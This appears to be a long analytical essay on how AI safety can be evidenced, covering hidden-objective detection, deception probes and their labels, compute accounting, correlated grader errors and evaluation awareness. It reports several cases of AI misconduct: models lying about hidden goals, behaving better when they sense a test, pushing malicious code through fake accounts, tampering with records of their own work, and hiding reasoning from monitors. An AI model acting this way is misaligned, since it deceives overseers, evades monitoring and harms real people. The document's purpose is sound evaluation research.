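Laws and official guidelines increasingly call for evidence that AI models have no hidden objectives and will not escape human control. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests cannot provide this evidence. If a model with a hidden objective conceals it throughout testing, its test record will match that of a model without one. The likelihood ratio for a clean record is then 1, however many tests the model passes.

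The paper's argument is narrower than its title suggests. It accepts that behavioural evidence is sufficient to show that a capability is present or to put limits on bias, and it concedes that interpretability is not mature enough to close the gap by itself. It proposes that the voluntary testing some developers already allow should also include probes, causal interventions and comparisons of a model before and after training.

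Identical denials support the case made by Hollinsworth and colleagues, who studied models trained to have particular hidden goals. Two of the models denied having the same goal in the same words, but only one was lying. Nothing in the transcripts could distinguish the two. The probe flagged 94 percent of the lies and 3 percent of the honest denials. In cases like these, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 31 in favour of a lie, and the absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 16 in favour of an honest denial.

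The probe might only have detected which model it was applied to. But in another test, probes distinguished a model's real hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997, which is harder to explain that way. An earlier team had found probes ineffective in the same setting. Researchers had deliberately trained these goals into the models, so it remains unclear whether the method would detect a goal that arose by accident.

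Behavioural evidence is also stronger than the argument implies if a model conceals its objective imperfectly. Two models that give the same denial in one conversation may behave differently in others. Suppose a model with a hidden objective would reveal it in one test run out of 1,000. It would have only a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 independent runs without revealing it, so a clean record would be about 20 times as likely from a model with no such objective. But evaluators do not know the actual rate, and a model that recognises tests might reveal its objective far less often in them than in real use.

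Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not have enough examples they can confidently label as strategic deception to measure how often a detector misses it. A probe that finds nothing therefore cannot verify that a model is honest either, unless researchers have good reason to think it would have detected the kind of deception in question. Redwood Research's earlier objection also applies, since an alarm that nobody can connect to harmful behaviour may persuade few people.

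### Where the labels come from

Researchers often label examples by judging behaviour, either themselves or with a language model. Hollinsworth and colleagues used Claude Haiku 5.5 to decide which of an agent's actions served its secret task. If a judge like this overlooks a subtle kind of sabotage, a probe fitted to its labels will learn to classify that sabotage as honest work. A test that uses the same judge will then count the probe's mistakes as correct. A probe that reproduced the judge's labels perfectly would add no evidence to the judge's verdict, even though it used internal activity rather than behaviour.

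Even a small rate of labelling errors matters when deception is rare. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74 percent of their training labels are wrong, based on a comparison with another language model's labels. This estimate misses any mistakes that both sets of labels share. If a judge wrongly labelled honest responses as deceptive at that rate, and only one response in 1,000 was deceptive, the mislabelled honest responses would outnumber the deceptive ones by more than seven to one.

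Some labels are doubtful because nobody knows what the model believes or intends. Smith and colleagues compare some apparent deception to a stick insect's camouflage, which misleads predators without the insect planning it. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may likewise have learned a reflex. Role-play can also make a label doubtful. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing the agent's posture and expression, so it may have been writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone.

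Prompts can also change what a model believes. Researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then struggled to get Gemini to drop the claim. If the instruction had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, it would be wrong to label the claim a lie.

A model's written reasoning can provide clearer labels when it includes a stated intention to deceive. But if researchers label every other response as honest, they will mislabel any deception that the reasoning doesn't mention. A probe that only detects talk about deceiving would then look accurate.

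A controlled experiment shows that the labels used to fit a probe may not settle what it measures. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave a model a secret bit (0 or 1) and rewarded it for telling the truth to an ally and lying to a rival. A version of Gemma 2 9B learned to lie to the rival every time. A probe fitted to conversations with the ally, using the secret bit as the label, had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, which means it ranked almost every pair of cases the wrong way round.

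In the training conversations, the truth and the answer the model was supposed to give were always the same, so the labels could not determine which one the probe measured. With the rival, the two were always opposites, and the same scores gave an AUROC of 0.994 for the answer the model was supposed to give. The probe's failure to identify the truth with the rival therefore does not establish that the model had hidden or erased it. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation identified the truth with an AUROC of 1.000, which shows that the information was still there. That probe had about twice as many training examples, so the mixture of conversations may not explain all of the improvement. It may also have picked up a copy of the bit, which was stated outright in the prompt.

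Checking a probe on honest cases would not reveal this problem. In another experiment, with Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both perfectly accurate on conversations with the ally. On the same set of conversations with the rival, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. To tell such probes apart, researchers need deceptive examples that they know are labelled correctly. Jayabahu had these because the experiment fixed the secret bit in advance, but Smith and colleagues say such examples are missing for strategic deception in real use.

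## What does compute accounting say about capability?

Behavioural tests and internal probes require access to the model. Compute accounting needs only a few facts about how the developer trained it, so an outsider can estimate the training compute without that access, sometimes before the model's release. The total is fairly easy to calculate, but inferring ability from it is much harder because models trained with the same compute can differ a great deal in what they can do.

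### Two estimates for DeepSeek-V3

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main ways to estimate training compute. Epoch prefers to count the operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

When a model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which brings the total to six operations. The alternative starts from the hardware:

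training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is typically 30 to 50 percent for a large run, because the chips are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory or from other chips.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and DeepSeek (2024) published the figures needed for both estimates. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the count is

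6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Someone who used all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get a total 18 times too high.

The main training run took 2.664 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the operations by the chip-seconds gives about 343 trillion operations per second per chip. The H800's peak speed is about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in less precise 8-bit arithmetic, so the implied utilisation is 35 percent of the 16-bit peak or 17 percent of the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek used a mixture of the two, so neither percentage is exactly right. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and assumed the typical utilisation would have estimated between 2.8 and 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations using the 16-bit peak, or between 5.7 and 9.5 × 10²⁴ using the 8-bit peak.

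The two methods seem to agree, since 35 percent is an ordinary utilisation, but both rely on DeepSeek's own figures. If the company had halved both the tokens and the chip-hours it reported, the utilisation would have been the same. The published chip-hours are also exactly 14.8 times DeepSeek's stated rate of 180,000 per trillion tokens, so the total may come from multiplying that rate rather than from a separate record. Comparing the methods cannot show that consistent figures are true, but it can expose figures that contradict each other. For example, a tenth of the chip-hours would have implied that the chips ran faster than their peak speed.

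Evidence from outside the company would be a better check. Epoch AI tracks data centres through satellite images and building permits. These can be used to estimate the most computing a company could have done in total, but not how much of it went into one model.

Many developers publish much less than DeepSeek. Epoch AI labels its best compute estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, with 90 percent confidence. For its most speculative estimates, including the one for GPT-4, the factor is 31. When Epoch knows almost nothing about how a developer trained a model, it sometimes estimates the training compute from the model's benchmark scores. It warns researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of compute and benchmarks, because the estimates would match the scores they were derived from.

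### From compute to general ability

The idea that more compute improves language models predictably dates from 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. In a typical scaling law, every tenfold increase in compute shrinks the avoidable part of the loss by the same proportion. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase parameters and training text at the same rate, whereas Kaplan's team had recommended increasing text more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) notes that later researchers traced the earlier mistake partly to the small size of the models in Kaplan's experiments.

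A lower loss does not show which tasks a model can do. To connect compute with ability, researchers need a separate measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index uses only benchmark scores and assumes nothing about compute, so comparing the index with compute tests whether they are related.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made that comparison with an early version of the index, fitted to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They found that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

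*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*.

Here *C* is capability, *F* is training compute, *k* is the benefit of adding compute, and *b* is the quality of the training recipe, meaning its algorithms and data. The estimates of *k* come from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, so *b* is constant within each family. The average *k* was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Closing that gap with compute alone would take about 500 times as much.

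That number is very uncertain. The three families, with only four models each, gave values of *k* from 0.12 to 0.20, which put the required increase between about 190-fold and 6,300-fold. Using every model with a compute estimate gives a *k* of 0.22, but larger models also tend to be newer and have better recipes, so some of the apparent benefit of compute comes from the recipe.

Individual models can be far from the trend. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how closely compute tracked the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of exam-style questions. Compute accounted for only 32 percent of the variation in scores. On average, ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent.

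Differences between developers explained part of the rest, but models from the same developer also varied widely. After allowing for release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. With equal compute, the more efficient model might score 65 percent and the other 35 percent. On a mathematics benchmark, the ratio was 186, possibly because some developers had concentrated on mathematics.

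Compute matters more for the very best models. Mertens and colleagues calculate that it accounts for 77 percent of the performance of the top model in the first period of their data, a Llama model, and 88 percent for the top model in the last period, GPT-4.5. The compute behind the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold between those periods, which outweighed most differences in efficiency. This result helps explain long-term progress, but it does not help rank two current models whose compute differs by a factor of two or three.

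Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ operations. But the data omit many of the strongest models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, because Epoch had no compute estimates for them. If those models got unusually good results from their compute, leaving them out would make scores appear to track compute more closely than they do.

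### Algorithmic progress

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, though the term also covers gains from better data. The same total compute therefore implies greater ability in a new model than in an old one.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about 6 each year, with a range of 1 to 50 across the three Llama families. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates the rate by tracking the model that reaches each level of ability with the least compute. Epoch AI's February 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, covers published estimates from 1.1 to 300 and gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

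This uncertainty carries over into any estimate of a new model's capability. With a *k* of 0.168, a year of twofold progress adds 0.12 units of capability at fixed compute, and a year of fiftyfold progress adds 0.66. The difference is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The uncertainty is about twice as large for a comparison with a model from two years earlier.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the closeness of three well-known estimates is not evidence that any of them is right, because they describe different things. The estimates, from Epoch, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and a study of AI prices, imply that the compute requirement halves every 8, 6 and 7½ months respectively. The first two concern training, for example, while the third comes from falling prices after an adjustment for cheaper hardware.

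The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on how much compute a developer has. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. After adding gains reported elsewhere, the researchers could account for less than a 100-fold improvement at that scale.

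They then compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one, which takes more compute for either design. If that pattern continues, most of the historical improvement was available only to developers with large budgets. Epoch AI takes the result seriously but points out that it involves extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of compute. Its review suggests that better training data explain much of the progress instead.

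### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as for all later training. They then began building reasoning models, which they train with reinforcement learning, rewarding successful attempts at a task. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reinforcement learning lets a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

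GPT-5 was the clearest exception to the old pattern. It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it scored 2.65 on the early version of the index, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. A forecast based on compute alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. Developers also publish too little about their reinforcement learning compute for anyone to fit a reliable trend.

Reasoning models also use much more compute when they run. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 74 billion for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. If such a model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, it uses about 100 times as much compute as it would for the answer alone. Its training compute is the same in both cases, but its chance of solving a hard problem may differ. Anyone estimating what a model can do therefore needs to specify how much compute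 it may use on each task.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for the effect of these changes on four measures of ability. On three of them, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth showed no acceleration. Reinforcement learning, written reasoning and heavier use of compute at run time all spread within a few months of each other, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

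An apparent acceleration can also be a false alarm. Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data in which progress was steady, and it reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. Even if the method detected every real acceleration, it would be only about 2.6 times as likely to report one when progress had accelerated as when it was steady. In the real data, progress appeared to speed up by a factor of 1.95 in the spring of 2024, just short of the factor of 2 that the method required.

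Distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, makes it harder to decide what to count, because a low total for one model can leave out a large amount of compute used elsewhere. DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series to teach DeepSeek-V3 to reason. The count of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations excludes the compute used for the teacher and for DeepSeek's earlier experiments. Epoch AI cites an older case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with about 3 percent of the training compute.

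### What a compute estimate can support

Knowing a model's compute and release date narrows the plausible range for its general ability and helps evaluators notice claims that deserve a second look. Suppose efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found. If evaluators pick two models at random from the same developer and period, the chance that the first is at least ten times as efficient as the second is about one in eight. The chance falls to about one in 80 for 100 times and about one in 2,700 for 1,000 times. Differences between developers make large gaps more common, and real data may have more extreme cases than a bell curve predicts.

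By this standard, a claim that a new model matches a rival with a tenth of the compute is unremarkable. DeepSeek-V3 beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on code and mathematics with about an eleventh of the active parameters. If the two models trained on similar amounts of text, DeepSeek-V3 used about an eleventh of the compute, which is well within the normal scatter. A claim to match a rival with a thousandth of the compute would need a special explanation. The model might have learned from a stronger one or seen the test questions in training, the developer might have understated the compute, or the result might be a real breakthrough.

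If a model trained with a very large amount of compute fails tests that much smaller models pass, evaluators should suspect poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance before concluding that it lacks the ability.

Compute is much weaker evidence about a particular skill than about general ability. Epoch AI found that the correlation between single benchmarks and its index ranges from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. At 0.46, general ability accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in scores on a benchmark, and compute provides only an imperfect estimate of general ability.

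The best models also have different strengths. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable 5.1 was ahead on software engineering, 167 to 164. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. Developers can add or remove a skill by changing the training data while leaving the total compute almost the same. An estimate of total compute therefore can't establish whether a model can find a security flaw in a web server.

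Physicists can estimate a cosmic ray's energy but cannot trace it back to its source. Similarly, training compute gives a rough idea of how capable a model is likely to be, but not of which tasks it will do well. Compute is weaker evidence than this comparison suggests, because physicists infer a cosmic ray's energy from the shower the particle produced, whereas compute is only an input to training, and developers differ greatly in how much capability they get from it.

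### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (European Commission, 2025). According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or expecting to reach it, and explain how it estimated the compute. The provider must also take steps to keep the model safe and secure. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

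The main objection is that compute is too loosely related to danger. Training DeepSeek-V3 took a third of the threshold compute, yet DeepSeek found the model comparable to leading closed models of its time, including GPT-4o. Algorithmic progress makes the problem worse each year. If training becomes ten times more efficient each year, a developer can match a model that took 10²⁵ operations with 10²⁴ a year later. A model can also exceed the threshold without having any dangerous skill. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 50 times the threshold, but that total does not show what Grok 4 can do.

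Defenders of the threshold can reply that it creates only a presumption. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider can contest the classification with evidence about what its model can do. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Regulators can apply a compute threshold before anyone has tested the model, and providers can often tell in advance whether they will cross it.

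This reply is more convincing for models above the threshold than below it. A provider that crosses the threshold has to notify the Commission, and behavioural tests can then correct a false alarm. If a capable model is trained with less compute, no notice is triggered, and the Commission has to learn about it in some other way. Near the threshold, even a good outside estimate may not show which side a model is on. For example, an estimate of 5 × 10²⁴ operations, uncertain by a factor of 3, is compatible with a true total above or below the threshold.

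## Which biases do the AI channels share?

Behavioural tests measure outputs, internal probes measure activations, and compute accounting measures arithmetic. But the same benchmarks, companies and language models help to produce all three kinds of result. Any shared bias limits the likelihood ratio, and adding more channels with the same bias cannot raise that limit. Researchers have measured some of these connections, while others are only plausible.

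### Benchmarks behind every channel

Many behavioural tests are benchmarks. Researchers also use benchmarks to test probes, such as the deception scenarios in MASK and SHADE-Arena. Compute accounting needs them too, because researchers can estimate ability from a count of operations only by fitting a line through the benchmark scores of earlier models.

In the earlier contamination example, leaked questions raised a model's score from 50 to 57.5 percent. If the same questions had leaked to every developer, earlier models with the same compute and equally good training would also have scored 57.5 percent, so the compute trend would predict 57.5 percent for the new one. The two channels would agree, and both would be 7.5 points too high. A model whose developer had kept the leaked questions out of its training data would score 50 percent, and evaluators might suspect it of underperforming on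 purpose.

The effect on probes is less direct. If researchers use a benchmark's answer key to label what a model knows, a mistake in the key becomes a wrong label. These mistakes can shift results either way, unlike leaks, which push scores up.

Some dependence between the channels is certain, because Epoch AI builds its capability index entirely from benchmark scores. But no study appears to have measured how much error passes from benchmarks to the other two channels. Private tasks, such as most of those METR uses, should reduce this transfer.

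### Graders that make the same mistakes

Evaluators often use a language model to grade another model's work. To guard against one grader's mistakes, they can use several from different companies, but this helps only if the graders make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, where the questions have three wrong options, the models matched 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent for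 random choices.

These baselines are somewhat too low, because models with nothing else in common can pick the same tempting wrong answer, but the pattern across models is still informative. Two models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy went with about 5.5 points more agreement. Choosing graders from different companies therefore does little to make their errors independent if all of them are very accurate.

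Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. If each answers 90 percent of four-option questions correctly, the expected agreement is about 81.3 percent. If the two models being compared actually agree on 90 percent of the questions, their similarity is 0.46. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more often than their accuracies explain. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

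Goel and colleagues then had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Each grader gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because accurate models resemble accurate graders, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the team controlled for accuracy. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51 percent to the small Qwen model's 41.

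Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, but the studies are not fully independent because both used data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. A faulty answer key could also create this pattern on its own. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same mistake. Suppose the key is wrong for 5 percent of a set of four-option questions and the models' real errors are independent. Among the questions where both models are marked wrong, two models that are right 60 percent of the time would give the same answer on 37 percent, and two that are right 90 percent of the time would do so on 78 percent.

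The same doubt applies to newer graders. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.41 independent graders. Five small open-weight models were right 66 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.20, which made them equivalent to 2.77 independent graders.

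If 5 percent of RewardBench's labels were wrong, the apparent errors of three graders would correlate at about 0.56, even if their errors were otherwise independent. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10 percent of the labels at random barely changed their main result, but they tested this on weaker graders, for which wrong labels would account for a much smaller share of the apparent errors.

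Two other results suggest that faulty labels are not the whole explanation. Faulty labels would also make strong and weak graders appear to err together, with a correlation of about 0.1, but Hossain and colleagues measured 0.07. On a second dataset, on response safety, the three graders were right only 71 percent of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Random labelling mistakes could produce that correlation only if about 24 percent of the labels were wrong.

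Shared biases can make graders much less reliable than independent ones, even when they agree unanimously. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models averaged about 68 percent. They agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9 percent of those, or odds of 10 to 1. Nine independent graders of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99 percent of their unanimous answers, or about 10,000 to 1. Kohli chose many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable answers. But the difficulty of the pairs explained only 7 to 14 percent of the panel's overall shortfall on this dataset.

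When one model grades another's capability, the direction of the bias depends on which is stronger. Kim and colleagues found that a grader overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrates more accurate models, because it can't credit their right answers to questions it gets wrong. An old grader could therefore make a new model look less capable than it is.

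If a grader overlooks a kind of sabotage, a behavioural test makes the model look safer than it is, and a probe trained on the grader's labels repeats the mistake. Graders can also raise false alarms. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. A language model that graded the runs flagged some as sabotage, but every flag that people reviewed was wrong.

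Researchers have measured the correlations between graders, though faulty labels may inflate them. No one yet knows how often one grader's mistake misleads both a behavioural test and a probe.

### What developers supply

Outside evaluators depend on developers for access to closed models. The AISI study tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 but had to use the later version for one comparison because the snapshot was unavailable. The evaluators could read the Claude models' full written reasoning but not GPT-5's. If GPT-5 had mentioned only in its reasoning that it was being tested, they would have missed it.

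Access to a model's internal activity is even rarer. Seth and Sankarapu point out that Apollo's deception probe required the model's weights and activations, which outside evaluators do not routinely get. For closed models, much of the evidence from probes therefore comes from the company that also reports the behavioural results. Compute estimates often depend on the same company's data. For DeepSeek-V3, both methods of estimating compute used the company's own figures.

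Behavioural tests and probes could share an error if both are run on a different version of the model from the one released. If a developer changes a model after evaluation, the two channels may agree about a version that nobody will use. Late changes usually add little to total training compute, so compute accounting would not share this error or reveal it.

Developers have an incentive to make their models look capable to customers and safe to regulators, and perhaps to report compute below a legal threshold. These incentives don't show how biased their reports are, and companies do publish unflattering results. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors. OpenAI disclosed that agents running GPT-6 Astra had tried to tamper with records of their own work. Such disclosures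 make wholesale concealment less plausible, though outsiders cannot tell what a company has left out.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. On 2 December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that help people oversee AI agents are weakening. According to 凤凰网, in 96 percent of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. In the technical report behind the announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties that help oversight are weakening faster than the team had expected.

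The 96 percent figure measures awareness, not how often awareness changed the model's behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real jobs. If it suspected a test in 96 percent of test runs and behaved perfectly whenever it did, evaluators would measure a rate of 0.4 percent, 25 times too low. If its suspicion made no difference, they would measure 10 percent. The size of the bias depends on how much behaviour changes, which is harder to measure than awareness.

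Anthropic uses a stricter measure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means that internal evidence links evaluation awareness to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The score does not measure whether awareness made the choice better or worse, and cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating that effect.

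#### Suppressing awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

To estimate the effect, researchers can use a causal intervention. If *h* is the activation vector at one layer and *v* is the direction associated with some concept, they replace *h* with

*h* + *λv*,

where *λ* is positive to strengthen the concept and negative to suppress it.

In 2025, Anthropic did this with features linked to recognising tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had become stronger during training. They responded to staged emails meant to tempt the model into blackmail.

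Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes automated audits in which the team suppressed such features. In one scenario, the model had an incentive to train a system on user data marked "do not use". It normally refused, but with one such feature suppressed, it used the data while stating that this violated the policy. In another, it normally recognised the test and declined to take part, but with a feature suppressed, it kept maximising a mine's production after learning that the mine was poisoning villages downstream.

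Suppressing the features generally made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more often across the audits, but never more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Awareness therefore seems to explain part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, but probably not all of its improvement over those models.

Anthropic also sampled an earlier snapshot of the model without changing any features, taking ten responses to each of 100 staged temptations. Among responses that did not mention testing, the strength of the features predicted misconduct only weakly, and Anthropic concluded that they explained a small but nonzero part of the variation in misconduct. Awareness of a test also need not involve deception, since it might simply remind the model of its principles.

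#### How reliable the interventions are

Experiments of this kind can overstate the effect of awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) warns that a direction meant to represent awareness may overlap with one that controls refusal. Suppressing the awareness direction could then make a model misbehave by weakening refusal, even if recognizing the test had no effect on its behavior.

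These directions are also hard to interpret. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that in the open model GPT-OSS-20b, strengthening features related to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features related to scheming. A rise in evaluation awareness therefore does not establish that a model is scheming against its evaluators.

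The experiments can also understate the effect of awareness if they remove only part of it, in which case unchanged behaviour is weak evidence that awareness does not matter. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that outputs a marker when it treats a prompt as an evaluation. Adding a statement that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero, but changing the activations worked less well.

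More recent evidence is mixed. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this awareness had so far had only "modest behavioral effects". Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research could not rule out that awareness partly explained Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

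#### When awareness makes behaviour worse

Recognising a test does not always make a model more careful. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

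Some of the misconduct may therefore come from models believing that no real people are at risk. If so, tests would overstate the danger in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such misconduct as important evidence of misalignment. The July incident supports their recommendation, because the model acted on real people while believing it was in a simulation.

Newer models behaved better in this situation, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement. Behaviour in the test alone may not settle the question. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that accidentally reacts to features found only in tests from one that uses those features to pursue different aims in different settings. Both kinds of model can behave identically throughout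 an evaluation.

#### More realistic tests

Evaluators can make models less aware that they are being tested by making tests look more like ordinary use. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and working patterns of a real coding assistant. When they ran everyday tasks in this setting, models could barely tell these runs from records of real use, and the best model was right 62 percent of the time. But the models still recognised many of the sabotage scenarios as tests.

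Part of that suspicion came from the tasks rather than from unrealistic details. The test may still be representative if similar tasks would arouse the same suspicion in real use, but if a model encounters such tasks only in tests, its suspicion is a reliable clue that it is being tested.

Awareness could affect probes in a similar way. Researchers often take their deceptive examples from staged scenarios and their honest ones from ordinary conversations. A probe fitted to both might detect staging instead of deception. It would then appear to confirm the behavioural test on other staged scenarios but could miss real deception. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a related warning that prompt format can distort the results of probes for awareness itself.

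Written reasoning does not solve the problem, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching.

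Direct experiments indicate that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, though the size of the effect remains uncertain. This awareness could plausibly cause an error in a behavioural test and a probe together, but these experiments did not measure that. It cannot change how much compute a developer used.

### Looking only where suspicion has fallen

Researchers often examine a model's internal activity only after its behaviour has raised a concern. One Anthropic system card reports isolated cases of a model deceiving by omission, followed by an interpretability investigation of that behaviour. Such an investigation is a directed search, like the telescope search for the kilonova in 2017.

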